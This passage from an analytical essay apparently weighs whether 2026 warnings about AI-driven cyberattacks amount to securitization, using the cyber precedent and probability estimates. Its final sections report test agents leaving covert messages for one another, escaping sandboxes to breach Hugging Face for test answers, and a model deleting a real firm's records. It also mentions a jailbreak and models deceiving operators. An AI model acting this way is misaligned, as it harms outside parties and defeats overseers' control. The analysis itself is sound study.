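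The one-sentence statement is a securitizing move because it treats human survival as at stake. It isn't hypersecuritization, because it names an outcome without describing how AI would cause it or how fast. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

By 2026 many of the warnings were about hacking. In March, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic was privately telling senior American officials that its unreleased model Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. A week later an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about a "world-shaking cyberattack" in 2026. BizPac Review's *Big Tech knows new AI models ripe for cyberattacks* (2026) quotes him as replying, "I think that's totally possible, yes." Michael Hayden, the former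 CIA director, went further in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* and called an attack of unprecedented scale "assured", perhaps in one year or five. Altman's claim can't be proved wrong because he said only that an attack was possible, and Hayden set no firm deadline.

### Which warnings count as hypersecuritization?

On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned about AI models that could carry out major cyberattacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in Regan's CNN report, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*. They asked organisations to fix faulty software, replace old systems and limit access to important ones.

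The five countries' cyber agencies had jointly published advice on Volt Typhoon in 2023, although a former intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, could not recall the countries ever issuing a joint public warning before. He also noted that outside experts did not consider the models a wholly new kind of threat. The agencies expected familiar break-ins to become faster, more frequent and possible for less skilled people. Their statement is an ordinary warning with an urgent deadline, much like *Computers at Risk* in 1991, because it does not describe one attack that sets off others across the economy.

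Part of the warning came true fairly quickly. In November Google reported that it had, for the first time, found attackers using AI to look for weaknesses and exploit them without human involvement. But attackers with such tools have not overwhelmed the defences of whole countries.

On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that it named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The signatories described a "limited window" for strengthening defences, which might last only months, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. They asked for larger security teams, better software and more information sharing. These are ordinary requests, and a list of possible targets is not a prediction that they will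 all fail together. Some signatories, such as the security company CrowdStrike, would profit if organisations followed the advice.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a much more extreme claim in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which was summarising a Financial Times article, he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The newspaper turned this into a scene set in 2027, in which people wake to find their e-mail and bank accounts no longer work, then public transport stops and factories explode. It described this as roughly Amodei's vision. The scene meets all four criteria for hypersecuritization, although the six-to-12-month estimate is for when agents might be able to take over the internet, not for how quickly the damage would follow.

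Amodei's proposals were milder than his prediction. He asked for external evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation.

*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, a November column for Axios (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), reported the views of more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cyber security, who unanimously expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. But the column compared the attacks to weather, which people learn to live with, and its best case was regular outages, with people losing access to a bank or to air travel for a day. According to Oikonomikos Tachydromos, a Greek business newspaper that summarised the column, it also noted that the United States has thousands of separate utilities and no single switch for its power grid, so even a successful attack would probably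 remain regional rather than cascade.

VandeHei and Allen also quoted a hedge fund, Bridgewater Associates, which was investing on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year. This estimate is more useful than Panetta's 2012 warning, which gave no probability. But a year without such an attack would not refute it, because Bridgewater put the chance of that at two in three.

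The opening of CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* is a clearer case of hypersecuritization. It describes a scenario in 2030 in which power, banks, flights, traffic lights and telephones all fail, while hospitals run out of backup power.

| Warning | Many sectors at once | Almost instant | Failures spread | No precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes statement | No | No | No | No |
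| August letter | No | No | No | No |
| Amodei's essay, as the Financial Times retold it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VandeHei and Allen's column | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| CSIS scenario | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Five Eyes agencies and the August signatories set a short deadline for preparing rather than describing an instant disaster. A deadline of a few months can also discourage debate, but it gives a parliament time to hold hearings, and people can check afterwards whether the deadline was right.

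### A week of outages

Between 12 and 17 November 2026 at least eight American systems failed, by the count in The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026). Four of the failures drew particular attention:

- Microsoft's e-mail and office services were disrupted for nearly 24 hours from 12 November. The company blamed an old software bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity.
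- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide on 13 November, after a newly installed router in Arkansas flooded old equipment with data. Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, according to Protos' *LIVE* (2026). Four days later the transportation secretary said the root cause was still unclear.
- Some customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble using their accounts on 16 November. The bank blamed an internal software bug.
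- The NSA's classified internal network had problems on 17 November, which the agency attributed to scheduled maintenance.

At a congressional hearing on 18 November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called these "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". A deputy director of the FBI told the same hearing that there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity, according to CBS News.

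Many people saw the outages as a sign of something worse. VandeHei and Allen called them a "mild preview" of what experts expected. In an earlier column, *Trust, but prepare* (2026), they told readers to reset their passwords, keep more cash and buy basic emergency supplies. Following this advice is an everyday security practice in Hansen and Nissenbaum's sense, because the advice connects a blank banking screen to the safety of the whole country and gives each reader something to do. *America's Outages Expose A Crisis Of Trust* (Al-Aqidi, 2026) describes customers at a survival shop in Los Angeles buying water and emergency kits while they talked about Microsoft and grounded flights. False warnings of a national blackout were spreading on social media at the time.

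Storms are reason enough to keep some cash and water at home. But a bank's software bug is no better evidence of a coming attack than the broken Danish prescription server was in 2007.

Marcus Rogers of Purdue University made a better argument to the Los Angeles Times. He asked how much easier it would be to stop these systems on purpose if a tiny human error could do it. The FAA's failure shows that one faulty installation can ground a country's aircraft, which is useful evidence of how much damage an attack could do, but it does not show that an outsider could reach that router. The failure also stayed within aviation. It cost airlines and passengers a great deal but did not bring down the banks or the power supply.

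Others thought that so many failures in one week could not be a coincidence. The head of an AI security company told the Los Angeles Times that it was "statistically improbable". *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) gives figures that make coincidence more plausible. Downdetector, a website where people report service problems, received nearly six million American reports in the week ending 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

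Five major outages every 30 days is about 1.17 a week. If they happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of three or more in a given week is 1 − e^−1.17(1 + 1.17 + 1.17²/2), or about 11 per cent, which is roughly six weeks a year. A cluster of three is therefore only weak evidence of a common cause. A CISA official who compared that week with the previous 52 also found that outages were up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk. The calculation ignores the size of the outages, however, and the grounding of flights was the longest since 11 September 2001.

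### Did the warnings help cause the outages?

Hurried software repairs, rather than an attack, may be the common cause of some of the failures. AI models can find software flaws very quickly, so companies and agencies are under pressure to install repairs before attackers use the flaws, and a hurried repair can break a working system. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), two unnamed people told a trade publication that most of the outages appeared to be linked to rapid patching with AI. Clayton himself connected the NSA's trouble to urgent repairs to PHP, the software behind many websites.

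Not all engineers accept this explanation. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that the incidents had very little in common, and that the problem of one overloaded system overloading the next was decades old. Another engineer suggested in Rands in Repose's *Is Everything Broken?* that companies were making complicated changes before the busy shopping days after Thanksgiving. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cyber security official, blamed hurried patching for some of the failures, but FOX 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages* points out that nobody had established that it caused all of them.

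If hurried patching did cause some of the outages, the warnings may have contributed. The Five Eyes had told organisations in June to repair their software promptly, and the signatories of the August letter had given them months to prepare. People then treated outages that this hurry may have partly caused as confirmation that the danger was real. The advice to patch was still good, since leaving known flaws open would have been worse. But the risk of causing outages is a reason to measure preparation by how many repairs work rather than how fast organisations install them, as the August letter recommended.

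### Secret tests for dangerous models

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the NSA and CISA to determine when a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". According to The Cipher Brief, they do this through classified benchmarking, which means running standard tests on models in secret. The order asks, but does not require, developers to let the government examine such models for up to 30 days before release. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse to coordinate fixing flaws, and other parts of the order aim to get defensive AI to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

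The NSA has the technical staff to test whether a model can break into a network, but deciding how much of that ability is too much is a political choice. A strict threshold might keep a dangerous tool from criminals but also delay one that a hospital could use to find weaknesses in its own network. No test result can determine how much delay is acceptable. If the threshold comes out of a classified process, citizens may mistake a political choice for a technical measurement, which would be a case of technification.

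Secrecy has some justification. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to look harmless on them, and a detailed report on how a model broke into a power company would help criminals. But the agencies could keep the test questions secret and still publish what they measure, where they set the threshold and which models cross it. Outsiders cannot correct a secret benchmark as they corrected the American draft rule on hacking tools. Regan reported that in June dozens of security researchers and company executives asked the administration for "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks.

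The NSA's involvement again raises the cyber-security dilemma, since the agency has a use for models that find undisclosed flaws. If its staff can use a model during the 30 days before release, they may learn of weaknesses before the manufacturers do. The clearinghouse would help most if the NSA had to pass on what it finds. Otherwise, the same closed process that decides which zero-days to keep would decide whether these flaws are repaired or exploited.

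### The suspension of access to Anthropic's models

Also in June, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' use of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around the safeguards that stop it from giving dangerous help. Regan called the order one of the most far-reaching actions any government had taken in response to a model's abilities. The company and the administration were still in talks when the Five Eyes issued their warning.

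This is the best candidate for an exceptional measure in the AI case. The government acted on what a model might enable people to do, and it excluded people by nationality rather than conduct. The measure would not have excluded an American criminal, but it would have excluded a British hospital's security team, even though Britain's intelligence agencies were about to co-sign the June warning. The British plan for accredited researchers has the same weakness.

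It is harder to say whether the action broke any rules. The Cipher Brief describes it as an export restriction on national security grounds, and governments have restricted exports of sensitive technology for decades. Regan also notes that the United States has no consistent framework for regulating AI. The strict definition of securitization is hard to apply here because a new field may have few rules to break.

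The episode also complicates the suspicion that AI companies issue warnings to advertise their products. Anthropic did attract attention by saying that Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws, which may impress customers. But its warnings had also helped make officials nervous about its models, and the government then cut off a large group of its users. A company interested only in sales would have had reason to tone down its warnings.

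### An intelligence chief in charge

In early October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to VandeHei and Allen, by late November it was "scrambling" to understand the growing cyber risks while assessing almost daily reports of possible breaches. The Russian news site 72news.ru, relaying Axios, reports that officials hoped Clayton could bring the AI companies together, while JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon led an alliance on critical infrastructure.

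A task force breaks no rules, but Clayton's position resembles the dual hat at the NSA and Cyber Command, because he oversees the agencies that judge how serious the threat is and also leads part of the response. When he told Congress that the November outages were not an attack, outsiders had to take much of that on trust. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for a separate team of intelligence professionals to challenge the conclusion and report by 1 December. That would have been a useful check, although the team would also have had security clearances.

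### Has the audience accepted the claim?

Whether AI risk has been securitized depends on the claim and the audience. The White House has accepted that foreign hackers using AI are a national security problem, and Order 14409 would meet Balzacq's looser definition of securitization. But the White House has not accepted that AI development itself is dangerous enough that the state must slow it down.

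On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. The Associated Press reported that he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The companies' warnings of catastrophe had therefore produced only voluntary promises, which fall short of an exceptional measure.

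After several important systems failed in one week, Trump told reporters "It's fine", while some Republicans in Congress demanded briefings and some members of the public stocked up on supplies. The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) describes an administration struggling to give a consistent message. Officials had good evidence for denying an attack, but people had been told for months that attacks were imminent and had little reason to relax. Trump dismissed his national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, within days of the outages.

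Other governments have described similar dangers without taking the same measures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes loss of control and help with cyberattacks among its "systemic risks", but companies address them through risk assessments and reports to a regulator. The Copenhagen School would call this a politicized issue. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) also warns of loss of control. It covers risks from the content that AI produces as well, which fits the broad Chinese idea of information security. A government can therefore take catastrophic AI risk seriously without using emergency powers, and it can also treat the risk as part of concerns it already had.

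### The dissent of security practitioners

Many specialists say that AI leaders' catastrophic scenarios distract from what criminals and states already do with AI. One of them is Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, the industrial security company that analysed the second Ukrainian blackout. Antena 3, citing the Financial Times, reports that he thinks the danger is less severe than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise.

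Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, supports this view with figures. His team counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average growth of roughly 36 per cent a year. It counted 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, a pace that would bring the year's total to about 10,000, 41 per cent more than in 2025. So extortion was growing quickly before the newest models appeared, and the latest increase is only a little above the earlier trend. His team found no case that AI had carried out automatically from start to finish.

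These figures cover only extortion and stop in September, before Google reported the autonomous attackers. On 13 November the FBI also warned that hackers had been using ARTEX, a free program that runs AI agents, against banks, hospitals and energy companies since at least August. But van der Walt's count is good evidence that AI had not transformed the most common kind of serious cybercrime by the autumn of 2026.

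Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, plausibly argues that most hackers gain nothing from spending time and money on a zero-day if a deceptive e-mail gets them in for free. He says they mostly use AI to write messages that trick people into handing over their passwords. He suspects that the most capable states are stockpiling advanced exploits, but nobody outside those governments can count them.

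Lee is more worried about industrial equipment. Attacks on power stations and factories used to need rare expertise and months of planning, and the makers of Stuxnet reportedly built a replica of Iran's centrifuge system to test their code. Hackers can now use a language model to read the equipment manuals and study past accidents. Owners often protect such machinery poorly because it used to be hard to attack. If Lee is right, AI weakens one of the main reasons to expect attacks like Stuxnet to remain rare, even if no swarm ever takes over the internet.

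In the autumn of 2026, hackers took remote control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiled the food and started fires. Nobody has shown that they needed AI to do it. Lee believes defenders could still win against attacks on industrial equipment, but he does not expect them to do the necessary work.

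## The argument from the cyber precedent, premise by premise

Critics of catastrophic warnings about AI often reply that officials said much the same about computer networks. Set out in full, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. For decades, officials and experts predicted a cyber catastrophe, and it did not come.
2. It did not come because they had overstated the threat.
3. Presenting computer attacks as a threat to survival favoured offence and secrecy over defence.
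4. People are now framing AI risk in the same way, under similar conditions.
5. Therefore, nobody should hypersecuritize AI.

Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance at the University of Kent, made the clearest version of this argument in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He starts in 1993, when two RAND analysts announced that cyberwar was coming, although few people were yet online. Fear of cyberwar kept growing even after Rid and Gartzke argued against the idea and Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine achieved little. Johansmeyer sees AI following the same path, which he calls "premature securitisation". He expects it to draw attention away from problems such as food security and disinformation. It could also cause needless escalation if governments rely on deterrence, as he thinks they mistakenly did with cyber.

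His remedy is the "relative de-securitisation of AI within cyber security", which is narrower than the conclusion above. He also dismisses fears of extinction, but we can learn little from the history of hacking about whether people could lose control of an AI system. He takes words like "could" and "may" in AI warnings as a sign that the warnings lack evidence. This argument is weak because any forecast needs such words, including his own suggestion that defensive AI could neutralise the threat.

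*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) argues that people securitized cyber threats by stressing catastrophic war over everyday espionage, and that AI companies and defence contractors now gain from similar exaggeration. Safety rules can keep a large company's smaller competitors out of the market, and fear of China helps contractors sell weapons. These incentives are a good reason to check such warnings, but companies can also profit from warnings that are true.

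### Did the catastrophe fail to come?

The first premise depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020), James Lewis counts an event as a catastrophe only if it has mass effects that include casualties and destruction, and by that standard there has been no cyber catastrophe. But his claim that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack is out of date. In 2025 a London hospital trust said a ransomware attack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death. Lewis was also wrong that nobody died in the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, which he used as a model for an attack on the grid. Researchers later estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone.

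*A critical look at the CSIS Report “Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe”*, a rebuttal on the industrial engineering website Control Global, argues that catastrophes have already happened. One of its examples is a 2000 attack that released more than 750,000 litres of sewage in Maroochy Shire, Australia. That was a serious local incident, but far smaller than the national disaster that officials had predicted.

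The US government rates cyber incidents on a scale from white to black. Black, the highest level, means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives, according to Matthews in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. An attack could therefore be rated black without killing anyone, and Lewis would not call it a catastrophe.

Financial losses have also been far below the predictions. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 widespread incidents since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 prices. Together they cost about $356 billion, not much more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. The most expensive was SoBig, a 2003 e-mail worm that cost an estimated $73 billion. By contrast, a 2015 study for the insurance market Lloyd's of London described a hypothetical cyberattack that would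 black out the northeastern United States and cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion.

Johansmeyer admits that his data are poor. Eight of his 20 sources are popular articles, mostly lists of the worst viruses. For eight incidents, his only source is Mi2g, a company that critics accused of spreading fear. If these figures are too high, the true losses were smaller, which would strengthen his argument.

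But most of the doubtful estimates are for worms released before 2005, so if they are inflated, his claim that cyber catastrophes have become much less severe is weaker. Some recent figures may also be too low. He counts $1.6 billion for the attack on Change Healthcare, about half of what its owner reported. Large incidents may also be getting more common again. His list has three between 2009 and 2022 and four in 2023 and 2024, though one of the four was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike rather than an attack.

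### What 35 quiet years can show

If every year from 1991 had the same chance p of a cyber catastrophe, and the years were independent, the chance of no catastrophe in 35 years is (1 − p)^35.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no catastrophe in 35 years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

Someone who in 1991 thought the yearly risk of catastrophe was equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent should now favour the lower figure by about 28 to one. The record is therefore strong evidence against repeated claims that a catastrophe was imminent. But it hardly helps to choose between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, because the same reasoning favours the lower figure by only about 1.4 to one.

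That difference matters for policy because a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, not far below what the White House requested for civilian departments' cyber security in 2025. In CSIS's *Cyber Solarium and the Sunset of Cybersecurity*, a critique of a congressional commission's report, Lewis recommends that officials ignore proposals aimed at "imaginary catastrophes" or give them low priority. This is good advice if the risk is tiny or the proposals would not work, but the lack of a catastrophe so far does not show that either is true.

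The calculation also assumes that the risk was as high in 1991 as in 2026, although far fewer banks and power stations were online then. If the count starts in 2011, a yearly risk of 10 per cent would still leave a 19 per cent chance of no catastrophe by the end of 2026.

The record is least informative if the risk has only just changed. If the yearly risk was 1 per cent until 2025 and rose to 10 per cent in 2026, the chance of no catastrophe over the whole period would be 64 per cent, only slightly below the 70 per cent if it had stayed at 1 per cent. Bridgewater's estimate of a one-in-three chance of a destabilising attack within a year is about new conditions, so a long quiet period cannot refute it.

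Some evidence suggests that conditions are changing. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* warns insurers that past losses are not enough to predict future ones. According to Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026), the European Central Bank argued in November 2026 that AI agents reduce the expertise an attack requires, so attackers are increasingly limited by money more than by skill. Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure* reports that India's computer emergency team described a criminal campaign in which AI tools cut the time between a break-in and the damage from days to a few hours.

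On 30 November CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at federal agencies and infrastructure operators. It added that the tools had changed only the speed and scale of attacks, not attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Faster and more frequent attacks will probably cause more ordinary harm. Whether they make a catastrophe more likely depends on what has prevented one so far.

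### Exaggeration, prevention or restraint?

There is direct evidence for the second premise. Lewis recalls that a man who wrote one of the first alarming reports of the 1990s was asked why he had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor when one was clearly not going to happen. He replied that he had hoped to scare people into action. His answer shows that at least one influential warning was a tactic rather than a forecast, though it does not show that others were insincere.

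Another possible explanation is that disaster was prevented, although there is little evidence that the warnings themselves prevented it. Luck also played a part. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a back door that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, a free program found in most versions of the Linux operating system. If he had ignored the delay, whoever hid the back door might have gained access to a vast number of servers.

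CyberCube, which sells models of cyber losses to insurers, argued in InsuranceERM (2023) that near misses make far larger losses "quite plausible". It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it acknowledged that the world economy had so far been fairly resilient.

Attackers' restraint is a better rival explanation. Lewis himself argues that Russia and China could do serious damage but fear retaliation and get more from espionage and political pressure. A Cato Institute reading list summarises a similar argument by Lindsay, that deterrence produces many anonymous attacks of low value and few of high value. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts the cost of major state-caused incidents at $40 billion over 26 years, roughly a ninth of the total in his longer list. So the most capable attackers seem to have caused a small share of the losses, as one would expect if they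 were holding back.

If catastrophic cyberattacks haven't happened because attackers held back, then people who warned about attackers' abilities may have been right about those abilities but wrong to assume that attackers would use them. Attackers can also stop holding back in a war. Lewis wrote in 2020 that Iran's abilities were improving, but that it would cause major damage only if it had decided on a major armed conflict with the United States. Such a war came in 2026 without a catastrophic cyberattack, which suggests that Iran lacked the ability to carry one out. But this is weak evidence about China, which has far greater resources.

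Lewis's other explanation was that criminals and most states lacked the skill to cause physical damage, and that criminals had no financial reason to try. The financial argument soon looked doubtful, because Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers a $4.4 million ransom in 2021. Lewis was right about skill in 2020, but AI may now supply it.

The second premise is therefore only partly right. Officials overstated how soon a catastrophe would come, sometimes deliberately, but nobody has shown that they also overstated what a determined state could do.

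### Did the framing produce offence and secrecy?

In the United States, the offensive and secret side of cyber policy proved more durable than the civilian side. But governments may have wanted offensive tools regardless of warnings about a cyber Pearl Harbor. The NSA had been secret since its founding in 1952, and neither Stuxnet nor Cyber Command began as a response to such warnings. North Korea built one of the world's most active hacking forces without having to persuade its public.

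The framing may still have made these choices easier to fund and defend, but it did not determine them, since Britain heard many of the same warnings and created a public-facing defensive agency.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) suggests that American institutions shape how AI is framed at least as much as that framing shapes them. The study coded 25 texts from government, scientific bodies and the press by theme. In a 2019 report by a national security commission, which mentioned China 696 times, 10.67 per cent of the coded passages were about militarization and 3.34 per cent were about regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60 per cent were about militarization and 20.32 per cent were about regulation.

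Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to each body's mandate and to rivalry between states. A national security commission can be expected to write about rivals, and we cannot tell from word counts whether the alarm or the policy came first. But if their explanation is right, calmer language alone would not have kept the military out of cyber security. The third premise is more defensible if it claims only that alarm strengthens institutions that are already powerful.

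### Why the conclusion does not follow from one precedent

The fourth premise is true of a few AI warnings, which describe the same instant, spreading disaster, but it is much less clear that the conditions are similar. Even if they are, the argument generalises from a single case, and other cases count against it. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly complained that the response to swine flu had wasted public money and caused unjustified fear. Ten years later Covid-19 killed millions of people. Anyone who had concluded from swine flu that pandemic warnings were hype would have been badly prepared for it.

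The argument also assumes that something better would replace the alarm. Its supporters and critics have proposed at least three alternatives.

### Manage AI as a risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to treat AI as a risk rather than a threat, and eventually as a matter of normal politics. In their scheme, a threat comes from an enemy and justifies secrecy and exceptional measures. A risk is a set of conditions that could lead to harm, and justifies precautions such as safety margins. In normal politics, governments weigh safety against other goods. Biden's order, for example, required developers of the largest models to report how they trained and tested them, much as makers of medicines and aircraft must.

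But ordinary measures may be too weak for a severe danger. President Trump, for example, revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that if a government wanted to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability, it would probably have to securitize AI first. They accept that a national security motive can sometimes help everyone. If the United States made companies guard their models against Chinese theft, for instance, criminals would find it harder to steal them too.

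### Keep the alarm but put civilian defence first

Others accept that the danger is urgent but want civilians to lead the response in public. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urges the United States to make this designation, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. In *Securing the Frontier*, Stifel argues for preparation instead of panic. She wants stronger incentives to build security in from the start, and honesty about which cyber security measures have failed.

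People who warn about a threat do not control who responds to it. Hardly anyone in Washington denied the cyber threat, yet CISA's staff shrank while Congress was adding money for offence. A new designation would not protect the agency from further cuts. Supporters would also need to secure its budget and duties in law, and Congress might be less interested in doing that than in hearing warnings.

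### Borrow routine cyber practice

The third proposal is to copy what security staff already do, which does not require anyone to settle how likely a catastrophe is. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, recommend defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that no single one has to be perfect. They offer three ways to check for gaps:

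- A functional framework lists the jobs an organisation must do, such as guarding against dishonest insiders, and the results each job should achieve.
- A lifecycle framework assigns safety work to each stage of a model's development and use.
- A threat-based framework catalogues the methods attackers use, so that defenders can prepare for them.

Ee and colleagues would start with the functional framework because it is the most developed. They applied the first two frameworks to the voluntary promises that leading AI companies made in July 2023 and found large gaps, including in how companies would review a model before release and respond to incidents afterwards. The threat-based framework covers only threats from hostile people, so it would miss accidents.

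Layers work best when they fail independently. If each of four independent layers fails one time in ten, all four will fail together once in 10,000 times. The calculation no longer holds when one event can defeat several layers, as Ee and colleagues' own example shows. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released a nuclear bomb with four safety mechanisms. The break-up and the fall defeated three of them, and a single switch prevented the explosion. An AI system that could deceive its operators might likewise get past several safeguards at once, so testing each safeguard separately would give a false sense of security.

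## Where AI differs from cyber

A system that gets around its own safeguards has no close parallel in the history of hacking, where the danger nearly always came from people. If AI differs from computer networks in how likely a disaster is, how much damage it would do or who would end up in control, the absence of a cyber catastrophe since 1991 is weaker evidence about AI. Some of the proposed differences weaken the cyber precedent in this way, while others leave it unchanged or make it more relevant.

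### A danger without an attacker

A cyberattack usually needs someone who wants to carry it out. Fear of retaliation may have held back governments, the most capable attackers, but an AI system that has escaped its operators' control has no territory to retaliate against and may not be deterred by the threat. Governments' past restraint in cyberspace is therefore no reassurance about loss of control of AI.

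People sometimes lost control of software before AI. In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. But the worm could only repeat the few methods of attack its author had programmed. In 2026 AI agents found their own ways into real systems that nobody had asked them to enter.

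The largest known case began at OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to leave one another messages and get online, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably unauthorized". Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

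On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the complaint describes about 700 agents and an attack lasting two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted internally to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI rejects the accusations as presented and objects that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem.

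Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In one, a model reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Anthropic's testers had connected these evaluations to the internet by mistake. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* notes that models in some of the year's incidents had been told they were in a simulation. Human error therefore explains much of what happened.

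The TechRadar article, by a manager at a security company, also treats OpenAI's case as a familiar failure to close off a network. OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment is the effort to make a model do what its operators intend. Both explanations fit, because the agents looked for a way out and the test was not sealed well enough to keep them in.

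### Are these the founding events that cyber lacked?

People who warned about cyberattacks invoked Pearl Harbor because there had been no cyber disaster to cite. Warnings about AI already cite incidents involving AI itself. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening.

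Whether he is right depends on how loss of control is defined. A United Nations scientific panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Under a stricter definition, in which operators cannot stop or correct the system at all, the July incident does not qualify, because OpenAI shut down the test runs once it understood what was happening. But it took a long time to reach that point. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. Engineers rebuilt the affected system in early July, and the agents were online again within days. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

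The incidents are good evidence for the first step of a loss-of-control disaster, in which agents act against their operators' intentions on real systems. Unlike Hiroshima, which gave a basis for estimating the effects of nuclear war, they give no basis for estimating the last step. Nobody can calculate from the theft of some test data what a more capable swarm of agents would do. Stuxnet is a closer comparison, since it proved that a method worked without showing that anyone could use it to paralyse a country.

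Incident counts add little evidence about AI risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. As with cyber incidents, these counts rise when people look harder, and they can include both harmless rule violations and serious break-ins.

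The lack of an enemy should also affect the politics of AI risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that American scientific and technical bodies mostly presented AI as a threat to humanity as a whole, which calls for cooperation between governments. National security agencies are better suited to dealing with an adversary, and a government can deter China but not a malfunctioning model. Rival governments may still race each other to build AI instead of cooperating, even if they share the danger.

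### Companies that build the models and issue the warnings

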